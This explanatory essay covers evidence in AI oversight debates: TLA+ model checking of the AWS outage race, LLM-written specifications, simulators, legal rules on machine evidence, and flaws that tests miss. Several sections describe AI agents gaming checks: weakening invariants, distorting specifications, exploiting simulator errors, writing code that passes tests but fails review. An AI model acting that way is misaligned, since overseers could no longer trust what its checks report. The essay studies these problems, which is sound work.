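On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in the software that manages Amazon's internet addresses triggered an outage of its DynamoDB database service in one region. The trouble spread to other services and lasted nearly a day. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) models the fault at its core. Here is a much simpler version. Two workers, A and B, keep a service's address list up to date. The lists have numbers, and a higher number means a newer list. List 0 is active at the start, A has list 1 and B has list 2. Each worker takes three steps:

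1. Check that its own list is newer than the active one, and stop if it isn't.
2. Make its own list active.
3. Delete all lists older than its own.

The design should guarantee that the active list always exists. A property like this, which must hold in every state the system can reach, is called an invariant. The model checker tries every order in which the six steps can happen. There are 20, and in 6 of them the active list ends up deleted. The model checker returns one of these as a trace:

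| Event | Active list | Lists that exist |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| A checks that list 1 is newer than list 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| B checks that list 2 is newer than list 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| B makes list 2 active | 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| A makes list 1 active | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| B deletes all lists older than 2 | 1 | 2 |

The service now points to a list that no longer exists. A's check was correct when A made it but out of date by the time A acted on it. A reviewer who reads one worker's instructions will find nothing wrong, and a test in which A finishes before B starts will pass. If the design joins steps 1 and 2 so that nothing can happen between them, only six orders remain, and the invariant holds in all of them.

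The trace is short, and a judge can follow it line by line. The proposer's remaining objection is that A can't pause between checking and acting in the real system. If the proposer says a lock prevents this, the judge can ask to see the lock.

The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 1,680 with three workers to 369,600 with four. Model checkers save work by exploring each state only once, however many orders lead to it, but the number of states also grows quickly, so people usually check a small configuration. A pass is therefore strong evidence that no order of events breaks the invariant, but only for the configuration checked, say two workers and three lists. The proposer may not cite it as proof for fifty workers without an argument that more workers introduce no new kinds of failure.

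### Model checking at Amazon

The best-known language for such models is TLA+, created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, and its usual model checker is TLC. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have used TLA+ since 2011 and have written more than 100 models, according to the talk *TLA+ at AWS*. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai credit TLA+ with finding subtle bugs early that testing would have missed.

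Many of Amazon's engineers found TLA+ hard to learn because it looks more like mathematics than programming, so the company also uses P, a language that describes a system as a set of communicating machines. Engineers used P to model the change that made Amazon's S3 storage service strongly consistent, meaning that anyone who reads a file after an update gets the new version. The model exposed several design bugs before the change went live.

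These are Amazon's own accounts, and they don't include the number of design bugs the models missed. But Amazon also describes a way to address the objection that the model is wrong. In 2023, it built PObserve, which checks logs from the running system against the P specification. If the specification forbids a logged event, then the specification, the system or the log is wrong.

### Can language models write the specification?

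Writing a specification for a model checker used to take too long for a debate. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that their earlier specifications of two systems took months of effort. A debater that could write a correct specification in minutes could use a model checker in an ordinary dispute, so it matters how often language models write correct ones. None of the studies below involved a debate.

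Language models still usually fail to write correct TLA+ specifications from a written description. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 205 specifications, and in the best result, 8.6% of runs passed the TLC model checker. In *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, the strongest model's specifications parsed 87% of the time and were correct 16% of the time.

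Part of that failure comes from naming, because TLC looks up each property by its exact name and the description often leaves the names out. When the experimenters supplied them, the strongest model's rate rose from 16% to 26%. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) removed the problem by comparing a specification's behavior with that of a human-written one, regardless of names. On the 90 tasks that this method could cover, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 was correct 38% of the time, compared with 32% under grading by name. GPT-5 was correct 11% of the time.

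Passing TLC can also mean very little. If the checker looks for an invariant called `TypeOK`, the model under test also writes its definition, so a specification that defines `TypeOK` as `TRUE` will pass that check. A specification that never leaves its starting state will also pass if that state satisfies the invariant. When *TLA+-Bench* regraded one fixed set of outputs, requiring that a pass involve real behaviour and a property that could fail, the share of correct outputs fell from 10.0% to 1.7%.

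In a debate, the invariant therefore has to come from the claim that the proposer fixed at the start. The critic can test whether the invariant catches faults by planting an obvious one in the specification, such as letting a worker delete the active list directly. If the model checker still reports no violation, its earlier pass was no evidence for the claim.

### Does the specification match the system?

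A specification can be consistent but describe the wrong system. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes researchers asking Claude to specify Etcd, a widely used database that uses the published Raft protocol to keep copies of its data on several machines. The result passed the syntax check and ran in the TLC model checker, but it was essentially the specification from the Raft paper and contained little about how Etcd itself works.

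The team's benchmark, SysMoBench, can detect this. It records real runs of eleven systems and splits each recording into transitions, each with the state before, the action and the state after. TLC then checks whether the specification allows each transition. The latest leading models averaged about 46% on this comparison and 41% on a check of important invariants, though nearly all of their specifications had correct syntax.

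One mistake involved ZooKeeper, a system that helps groups of servers coordinate, for example by electing a leader. Each ZooKeeper server keeps one vote from each other server, and a new vote replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both. If a server switches its vote from X to Y, the specification counts two votes where the real system counts one, so a model checker could find a "failure" in which the votes don't add up, and a clean rerun would reproduce it. The same specification could also hide real bugs. It rejected messages from a later election round than the server's own, whereas a real server updates its round number and then processes the message. A model checker would never explore what happens next, so it would miss any bug there.

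Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, shows how little the easier checks reveal. Four Claude models each specified a spinlock, a simple lock that makes a program wait in a loop until another program has finished. All four specifications passed the syntax check, the exploration of states and the check of three invariants. When Dubray replayed 28 transitions recorded from the real lock, the results differed widely:

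| Model | Transitions matched | Taking the lock | Releasing the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 of 28 | 14 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Fable 5 | 14 of 28 | 14 of 17 | 0 of 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 28 | 14 of 17 | 0 of 11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 28 | 6 of 17 | 0 of 11 |

Haiku's specification rejected every action and stayed in its starting state, where nothing can go wrong. It matched six transitions only because nothing changes in them. Fable 5's case is less clear. Its specification does release the lock when run from the beginning, but the release depends on an extra variable that the recordings don't contain. A proposer could fairly argue that the replay was wrong to start the specification in a half-defined state.

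These recordings are executable counterexamples to the model instead of the artifact. If the proposer claims that a specification covers everything the system does, one real transition that the specification forbids refutes the claim. A debater can therefore attack an opponent's model in the same way as an opponent's code. However, a recording covers only the code that ran while it was being made. In one SysMoBench run, an operation of a more complicated lock had no transitions to compare because the test scenario never used it.

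Language models do much better when they can check and revise their work. Specula, Cheng and colleagues' system, gives coding agents the code, the model checker and tools for recording real runs. The agents revise the specification until it allows the recorded behaviour, and then search it for violations. A violation can come from a bug in the code, a mistake in the specification, an invariant that the code was never meant to guarantee, or a combination of these. To tell these causes apart, Specula turns the model checker's trace into a test and runs it on the real code.

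MongoDB, another database, shows how a critic can end up checking an invariant that the system never promised. Under the Raft protocol, which MongoDB follows in part, a server may report an entry as committed only once it is in durable storage. MongoDB can deliberately relax this rule and report an entry as committed when most servers hold it in memory. A critic who checked the textbook rule would find a trace that breaks it, and that trace would also run on the real code. Specula's agents instead worked out the weaker guarantee from the project's revision history.

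Specula, using agents running Claude Opus 4.8, found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, and Cheng and colleagues say they reproduced every one in the code. They reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. They report no false positives, but reproducing a bug in the real code rules out a mistake in the specification without showing that the developers consider the behaviour wrong, so the 68 confirmations are the better measure.

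### The van with a 10-hour limit

Suppose the cold box lasts 10 hours instead of 8. The validator now approves the van's plan, since 9 hours is less than 10. But the drive along a road doesn't always take 2.5 hours. A simulator draws a random duration for each leg, adds up the journey, and repeats this many times to estimate how often the total exceeds 10 hours.

If the times for the legs are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 2.5 hours and standard deviation s, and each stop always takes 45 minutes, then the total time has a standard deviation of s√3. When s is half an hour, that is about 52 minutes, so the 10-hour limit lies 1.15 standard deviations above the average and the chance of exceeding it is about 12%. When s is a quarter of an hour, the limit lies 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the chance is about 1%.

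Nothing in the simulator can say which value of s is right. With 100 simulated journeys at s = 30 minutes, the estimate would typically land somewhere between 6% and 19%. A million would bring it very close to 12.4%, but that would only be a more precise answer to the question of what happens if s is 30 minutes. Other assumptions matter as much:

| Spread of each leg | Other assumption | Chance of exceeding 10 hours |
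|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Legs vary independently | 12% |
| 15 minutes | Legs vary independently | 1% |
| 30 minutes | Bad weather slows all three legs equally | 25% |
| 15 minutes | Bad weather slows all three legs equally | 9% |
| 15 minutes | Legs vary independently, but one journey in 50 has a two-hour breakdown | 3% |

As with the rare bad orders in the shop, the dispute has to be about how often the van is late, and a single simulated journey of 10.4 hours is not enough to settle that.

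Some simulators require fewer assumptions because they run some real code. In deterministic simulation testing, which Brooker and Desai say engineers at Amazon use widely, the real code of several machines runs on one simulated network. The tester controls the timing, the order of messages and the failures. The online shop's test with a slow stand-in for the bank does the same on a small scale, so the judge has to trust the stand-in but not a description of the modules.

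Simulators can also expose failures caused by quantities rather than by one wrong step. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally gets 60. A short burst of traffic makes every request time out, and customers' programs send each request three times before giving up. The server now gets 180 requests a second, so it keeps timing out after the burst ends. It could recover only if normal traffic fell below about 33 requests a second. Brooker and Desai call such failures one of the most important causes of cloud outages, and say that retrying a fixed number of times after a timeout remains common advice. Amazon increasingly uses simulation to study these failures. As with the van, the result depends on the inputs, here how many times customers retry and how long they wait between tries.

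### Runs that exploit the simulator

A search that rewards good results in a simulator will also find the simulator's mistakes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects early cases from programs that improve designs by repeated variation and selection. In a simulation from the 1990s, the program had to brake aircraft landing on a carrier as gently as possible. It used a force too large for the simulator to store, which overflowed to zero and earned a perfect score. The real force would have destroyed the aircraft. In another case, simulated creatures learned to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy from errors in the simulator's approximate physics and made them impossibly fast.

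Agents that write their own models can cheat more directly. Cheng and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for matching recorded runs may distort the specification until it matches, or weaken the invariants. A specification can match every recording by allowing any behaviour, or satisfy every invariant by allowing none, as Haiku's spinlock did. Specula therefore requires that the specification allow the recorded behaviour and that the model checker find no forbidden state that the code can't reach. The two checks together are harder to pass by cheating, although an agent could still fit the specification to the recordings and leave out whatever they don't cover.

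In an oversight debate, both sides have a reason to exploit errors in the simulator. A proposer trained to write plans that succeed in the simulator may learn to write plans that succeed only there. A critic may submit a simulated evacuation in which everyone gets stuck because the simulator has no way for two people who meet in a doorway to step aside. As with the faulty check on the YAML parser, the other side can respond by rerunning the plan in a simulator written by different people, or in a version with the suspected error fixed.

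### How courts treat simulations

Courts have to decide the same question when a party offers a computer reconstruction of a car crash. In the United States they distinguish an animation, which only illustrates what a witness says, from a simulation, which calculates what happened and so counts as evidence in its own right. An expert witness usually presents a simulation, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. The side offering it must show that four conditions are more likely than not to hold. For the van, they would raise these questions:

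| Condition in Rule 702 | Question about the van simulation |
|---|---|
| It helps the jury or judge decide | Is the arrival time in dispute? |
| It rests on sufficient facts or data | Where did the half-hour spread come from? |
| It uses reliable principles and methods | Has the simulator predicted past journeys well? |
| It applies them reliably to the case | Do the data come from the same roads and season? |

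A court decides this before the jury hears the evidence. The jury can still find an admitted simulation unconvincing.

Evidence rules have a gap when no expert testifies. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by Furman (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result from a person who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

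The committee proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. It would apply the four conditions to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same content from a witness would count as expert testimony. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal in May 2025, and the public could comment until February 2026. In May 2026 the committee decided to take no action for now and to keep working on a new draft. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof. The party offering the evidence would also have to notify its opponent early enough to give it a fair chance to respond.

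The rule was still a proposal in October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at hearings on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software. The van simulator illustrates the difficulty, because the new draft defines AI partly by its ability to "make predictions", and the simulator does that when it estimates arrival times. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

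Some objections to the rule would also apply to a debate. Commenters disagreed about whether an expert is always necessary or whether unbiased validation tests can show that a system is reliable without one. Others feared that the cost of experts would favour rich parties. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that hearings will require error rates, training data and validation studies, which the makers of commercial tools are reluctant to disclose.

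The committee also doubted that hearsay law could help, because its remedy for an out-of-court statement is to cross-examine the person who made it, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. In a debate, though, the opponent can do something close to cross-examination by changing one input of a simulator and running it again.

### Assumptions on the record

Debates over simulations could use three requirements from these legal disputes. The side that submits a run would disclose every assumption and its source in advance. It would also submit sensitivity runs, which repeat the simulation with different values to find where the conclusion changes. The opponent could then choose other values and have the neutral machine rerun the simulation with them.

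Suppose the proposer claims that the van exceeds the 10-hour limit on at most 5% of journeys, assuming a spread of 15 minutes per leg. The critic says the spread is 30 minutes. Sensitivity runs show that the claim holds up to a spread of about 21 minutes, as long as the legs vary independently. The judge can then ask for the van's logbook instead of choosing between two simulations. If 30 past journeys show a spread of 15 minutes, the true value is probably between 12 and 20 minutes, and the proposer wins the point. If they show 30 minutes, it is probably between 24 and 40, and the critic wins.

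The critic may reply that bad weather slows all three legs together. The claim would then fail at any spread above about 12 minutes, so a spread of 15 would no longer be small enough. The logbook can settle this too, but only if it records all three legs of the same journey.

Sensitivity runs vary only the assumptions that someone has written down. If nobody mentions breakdowns, changing the spread will not reveal them, so the critic should be free to add factors to the simulator as well as change its numbers. The proposer can then demand a source for any added factor, such as a repair record that shows one breakdown in 50 journeys.

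If there is no logbook, the judge can't decide whether the spread is 15 or 30 minutes, and further simulation won't change that. The judge can give a conditional verdict, for instance that the plan is acceptable if a few trial drives show a spread below 21 minutes. The proposer can also change the plan so that the spread matters less. Cutting each stop from 45 minutes to 15 brings the average journey down to 8 hours. The chance of exceeding 10 hours is then about 1% even with the critic's half-hour spread, or about 9% if bad weather slows every leg.

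## Which global flaws leave no executable trace?

In the dispute over the van, the critic always had something to run, even if the judge then had to question its inputs. Some global flaws give the critic less to work with:

| Flaw | Example | What a critic could run |
|---|---|---|
| Something that should happen never does | A refund that never arrives | Nothing conclusive, unless the system returns to an earlier state |
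| Several runs differ when they shouldn't | A login page that replies more slowly to known customers | Two or more runs together |
| The failure needs real scale, years of use or other people's reactions | Customers who abuse a generous returns policy | A run that costs too much or comes too late |
| One very rare input triggers the failure | A program that fails on a single number | One cheap run, but only if someone knows the input |
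| Nobody has agreed on what counts as wrong | Code that is costly to change | Any number of runs, none of which counts as a failure |

### Promises with no deadline

Suppose the shop promises that every customer who returns a kettle eventually gets a refund. A critic returns a kettle in a test copy of the shop, moves the clock forward 90 days and sees no refund. This doesn't refute the promise, because the refund could still arrive on day 91, and the proposer can give the same answer after any number of days.

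A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a customer paying twice, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a refund for every return. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined these terms precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it. Any finite run, however, could still go on to satisfy a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "every return leads to exactly one refund" combines "never more than one refund" with "eventually at least one", and a finite run can refute only the first part.

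Adding a deadline makes the whole promise testable. If the shop promises a refund within 14 days, a run that reaches day 15 without one is a counterexample. But the proposer could meet the deadline by refusing every unresolved case on day 13, and the customer still wouldn't get the money back.

A finite run can also be conclusive if the system returns to a state it has already been in. Suppose a refund waits for a fraud check, and a check that takes longer than 30 seconds puts the refund back in the queue:

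| Event | Refund | Fraud check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer returns the kettle | Waiting | Idle |
| The check starts | Waiting | Running |
| The check times out | Waiting | Idle |

The last state is the same as the first, so the steps can repeat forever. Model checkers find loops like this in finite models. The proposer may object that the loop requires the check to time out every time, and that checks usually take two seconds. The judge must then decide whether some customers, perhaps those with thousands of past orders, would always exceed the limit.

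The neutral machine can run the real code and compare hashes of the program's memory at two moments. If they match and nothing from outside affects the program, it will loop forever. But if the program counts its attempts, its memory is different each time, so the comparison can't show whether it loops forever. The proposer may then claim that a person takes over after the fifth attempt, and the judge can ask to see that happen.

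### Runs that are wrong only together

Suppose the shop's login page takes 120 milliseconds to reject a wrong password for a known email address, but only 40 milliseconds to reject an unknown address, because there is no password to check. The page shows the same message either way. Both replies are fast and correct, so each run passes on its own. But a stranger with a list of addresses can learn which ones belong to customers by timing the replies.

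The violated requirement applies to pairs of runs. If two login attempts differ only in whether the address has an account, a visitor should see the same response after the same delay. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties in their 2010 paper "Hyperproperties".

The critic can compare both runs in one test, as a metamorphic relation compares two outputs. Reply times vary, so one pair is weak evidence. If each time has a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, a page that treats everyone alike would show a gap of 80 milliseconds or more in this direction about 8% of the time. With ten attempts of each kind, the averages would differ that much by chance only about four times in a million. A critic that looks for failing runs will find none here, so the difficult part is thinking of the comparison.

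The proposer could pass the test by adding a fixed wait of 80 milliseconds for unknown addresses. When the server is busy and the password check takes 300 milliseconds, the gap in response times comes back. The test also doesn't cover other leaks, such as a "forgotten password" page that confirms an email only to real customers.

Some promises about a program depend on all its possible runs. Suppose a village clinic publishes how many patients were tested each month and how many tested positive, and promises that nobody can tell from the figures who tested positive. One month the figures are "3 tested, 3 positive", so anyone who knows who went for a test knows all three results. To show this by execution alone, the critic would have to run the clinic's program on every possible set of results and find that no other set gives those figures, whereas an argument takes one sentence.

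### Scale, years and other people

Some failures need more traffic than a test can afford. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time for a reply is

1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

The average response time is 20 milliseconds at 50 requests a second, 100 milliseconds at 90, and one second at 99. A load test, which sends artificial traffic to the system, would reveal little of this slowdown if it ran at half the real traffic. It can also use the wrong kind of traffic. If the test spreads its orders over 10,000 products, it won't show what happens when a sale sends nearly everyone to the same product.

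A proposer who knows the test traffic can prepare for it. For example, the shop could answer from a saved copy of the stock count when it gets busy, which keeps replies fast but sells kettles that are out of stock. A load test should therefore check that the answers are correct as well as fast.

Failures that take years to appear are often easier to demonstrate, if the critic understands the cause. A signed 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after about 25 days, but the critic can start it a minute before it overflows. If the shop's program keeps 1 kilobyte in memory for each order and never releases it, a test of 10,000 orders uses only 10 megabytes, but a million orders would use about a gigabyte. The critic can measure the growth per order and extrapolate.

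A simulator will show how people react to a change only if someone has built that reaction into it. If the shop introduces free returns, for example, customers may order three kettles and send two back. The shop could try the policy on 1% of its customers, but a competitor has no reason to respond to such a small trial. The proposer could also choose loyal customers for the trial, so the neutral machine should pick them at random. Even a well-designed trial affects real people, and it may finish long after the judge needs to decide.

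### One input in a billion

While building their benchmark of wrong contest programs, Sinha and colleagues found 21 that were written to give a wrong answer only when one specific, unlikely number appeared in the input. They suspect the programs were bait, since contestants earn points for breaking each other's work. An expert removed them from the benchmark.

If one input in a billion triggers a failure, three million random runs have about a 0.3% chance of hitting it. Someone who planted the trigger can still use it at any time.

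Reading the code works much better here. Sinha and colleagues describe the planted code as overt and expect that a language model could find it. A critic who reads the condition can submit the number that satisfies it, and one clean rerun then settles the dispute.

The machine can narrow down what to read by listing the code that no test has executed, which would often include such a branch. The list misses faults that have no branch of their own, such as a total that overflows for very large orders. The proposer can also shorten the list by adding tests that execute a line without checking its result.

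### Work that passes its tests and is still poor

The judge may also have all the runs it wants but no test oracle to check them against. Suppose the shop's owner wanted fewer complaints and commissioned an exact stock count, but most complaints were about late deliveries. Every claim about the stock count could be true, and the project would still fail.

Quality is a more common case. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured the difference between passing tests and doing the whole job. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR ran the tests that the projects' own developers had written for those tasks. The agent couldn't see these tests, and it passed all of them for a task 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, and none was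 ready to merge, meaning ready to become part of the project. They looked for five problems:

| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

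The reviewers estimated that the passing solutions would need another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task. Ordinary tools can check formatting, so formatting flaws do leave an executable trace, but unclear documentation does not. The percentages in the last column are very rough because there were only four passing solutions, and both projects have unusually high standards.

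In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of the models' patches, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

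The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions are a noisy measure of quality. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower by this standard than by the tests. The maintainers rejected some patches for bad style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, and better tests could have caught some of those.

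The tests rarely rejected good work. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one. That sample is too small to contradict OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark.

METR doesn't claim that models can't satisfy maintainers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise after a review, and newer models may do better. The important result for oversight debates is that test results and human judgments differed even on small patches, whose human versions changed about 17 lines on average. A debate about a whole codebase has far more room for such disagreement.

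### Turning reviewers' comments into tests

Reviewers' objections might become runnable if someone wrote a test for each. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried this with human comments on proposed changes to open-source projects. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, evaluates review tools individually and involves no debate.

| Stage | Comments left |
|---|---|
| Original comments | 1,313 |
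| A model judged the comment specific and checkable | 595 |
| A model wrote a test that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it | 481 |
| A coding agent, given only the comment, changed the code so that the test passed | 234 |

Zhang and colleagues don't count the dropped comments by kind. They describe the 718 that the first filter removed as questions, acknowledgements, praise and concerns that tests can't reliably check, so 718 overstates how many real flaws couldn't be tested. The best estimate comes from the next stage, where GPT-5.2 failed to produce a valid test in up to three attempts for 114 (19%) of the 595 comments that looked checkable. The 247 comments dropped in the last stage had tests that the coding agent couldn't satisfy, perhaps because the comment was vague or the test too specific.

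Most of the surviving tests don't run the program either. Only 42 of the 234 call the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect the source text or the list of functions the code offers. In one case, a database field could hold at most 200 characters, and a reviewer asked for Django's unlimited `TextField` instead. The test looks for `TextField` in the source. A review tool found the same problem but suggested a higher limit, and the resulting change failed the test.

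Such a test checks for one person's remedy rather than for the flaw. It would reject a different remedy that worked equally well, as did the SWE-bench tests that required a function called `get_annotation`. A proposer might also pass it by mentioning the expected word somewhere in the file without using it. If a critic submits such a test, the judge should give it the same weight as a quotation that a machine has looked up.

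Together, the four review tools led to passing tests for 97 of the reviewers' 234 comments (41%). They did relatively well on wrong behaviour and unusual inputs, and poorly on design and documentation. On maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to read and change, no tool exceeded 27%. Zhang and colleagues think the tools lacked knowledge of each project's conventions. For example, one reviewer wanted a setting read the same way as elsewhere in the project, although the new code worked.

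### Making structure runnable

A project can write some of its conventions as rules that a program checks. For example, the shop could forbid the order module from importing the payment module, and a short script could fail whenever it finds that import. The script will miss dependencies through a shared database table. The proposer can also pass the check by moving the forbidden call into a third module called "helpers", which leaves the code just as tangled.

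Many design rules exist only in developers' discussions. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) collects these rules for each issue in a benchmark and scores whether a patch breaks any that apply to it, separately from whether the patch passes the tests. Collecting the rules would help a debate because the client could approve them as claims in advance, but someone would still have to judge whether the code follows them.

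A formula can replace the rules altogether. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measure "structural erosion", the extent to which complicated logic piles up in a few functions. Each function's weight depends on its complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions it makes plus one:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10, where a function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its line count. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 19, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 2. The large function weighs 190 and the small ones 8 each, so erosion is 190/270, or 70%. If the proposer splits the large function into "part one" and "part two", each with nine decisions, both have a complexity of exactly 10 and erosion falls to zero,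 even though the code is no easier to understand.

A program's erosion score can also improve while the program fails tests more often. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps on which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### Asking for another change

The most direct way to find out whether code is hard to change is to change it. The neutral machine could run an agent that tries to add a second warehouse to the shop, and record whether the agent succeeds and how much work it takes. Three 2026 benchmarks do something similar, though not in a debate.

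Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of certain functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests, as the human code did. An agent then tried to solve the same follow-up issue on the human version and the agent-written version. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it succeeded less often on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

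The usual complexity measures of the rewritten functions didn't predict which follow-ups would fail. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code handled bad input or errors, for instance by returning an empty value where the human version raised an error. Tests could expose many of these differences, so part of what looked like poor structure was probably behaviour the existing tests didn't check.

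Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed sequences of three real changes in 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code left by their own earlier changes. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. But in 68% of cases that code already failed tests from the earlier changes, and the disadvantage disappeared when it passed them all.

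The two studies seem to disagree about code that passes its tests. Different models and tasks could explain this, but so could project size. Half of Pan and colleagues' projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code, so poor structure had little chance to cause problems. Agents had also done well in the cases where they kept every earlier test passing, so their code in those cases may have been better than usual.

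Orlanski and colleagues followed longer sequences, in which agents built 36 programs from scratch and extended them over 196 steps in total, given only a specification of each program's external behaviour. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, compared with 53% of the human projects whose histories the researchers examined. The average cost per step more than doubled from first to last, but nobody tried the same later steps on well-structured code, so part of the increase may come from harder tasks and larger programs.

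This method would need a baseline in a debate, since adding a second warehouse might be hard in any shop's code. Patel and colleagues had human code to compare with, but a judge usually has only the proposer's version. The judge could ask another model for a second version, though that would take a lot of computation for a large codebase. Even then, one attempt on each version would show little. If an agent succeeds half the time on one version and 5.6 percentage points less often on the other, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,240 independent attempts on each. Measuring effort wouldn't necessarily help, because when Pan and colleagues' agents solved a task from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code.

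The result also depends on which change is requested. Pan and colleagues found that agents did better when an earlier change had already touched the functions the next task needed. A proposer who guesses the request can prepare the code for it and neglect everything else, while a critic who chooses the request can pick one the design was never meant to handle. The client could instead list plausible requests and have the machine draw several at random after the proposer has committed to a version. This would still miss needs that nobody listed, and it would measure how easily an agent can change the code, which may differ from how easily people can.

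Tracking how much of the code people later rewrite doesn't settle whether it has such flaws either. Code can survive because people are afraid to change it, and survival is hard to compare. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that the same code by the coding agent Devin can appear to last longer or change sooner than human code, depending on how researchers measure it. The results also varied widely between projects. In one, people or agents later modified 17% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, though the 73% is based on only 30 lines.

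### When the judge trusts only runs

A judge who has seen many clean reruns may start to treat an argument without one as a bluff. A missing run is evidence against a flaw only to the extent that the critic would probably have found a run if the flaw existed. If a capable critic argues that customers can pay twice but submits no run, the judge has good reason to doubt the claim.

Suppose a critic argues that the order and payment modules are so tangled that every future change will be slow. Even if this is true, the critic might have only a 5% chance of producing a convincing run. If the argument had made the judge 50% sure, the lack of a run should lower that only to about 49%. A judge who discounts this argument as heavily as one about a flaw that a run would usually expose would wrongly dismiss it.

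None of these studies measured how often judges make this mistake, but it would matter more if the models were trained on the verdicts. The critic would learn to drop objections that it can't demonstrate by running code. The proposer would learn to avoid flaws that cause failing tests, but would have little reason to avoid others. The judge would then see fewer failing runs each month while the shop's code became harder to change. METR suggests that something similar may already happen in ordinary training, where models trained on automatic scores may become better at the parts of a job that a program can score.
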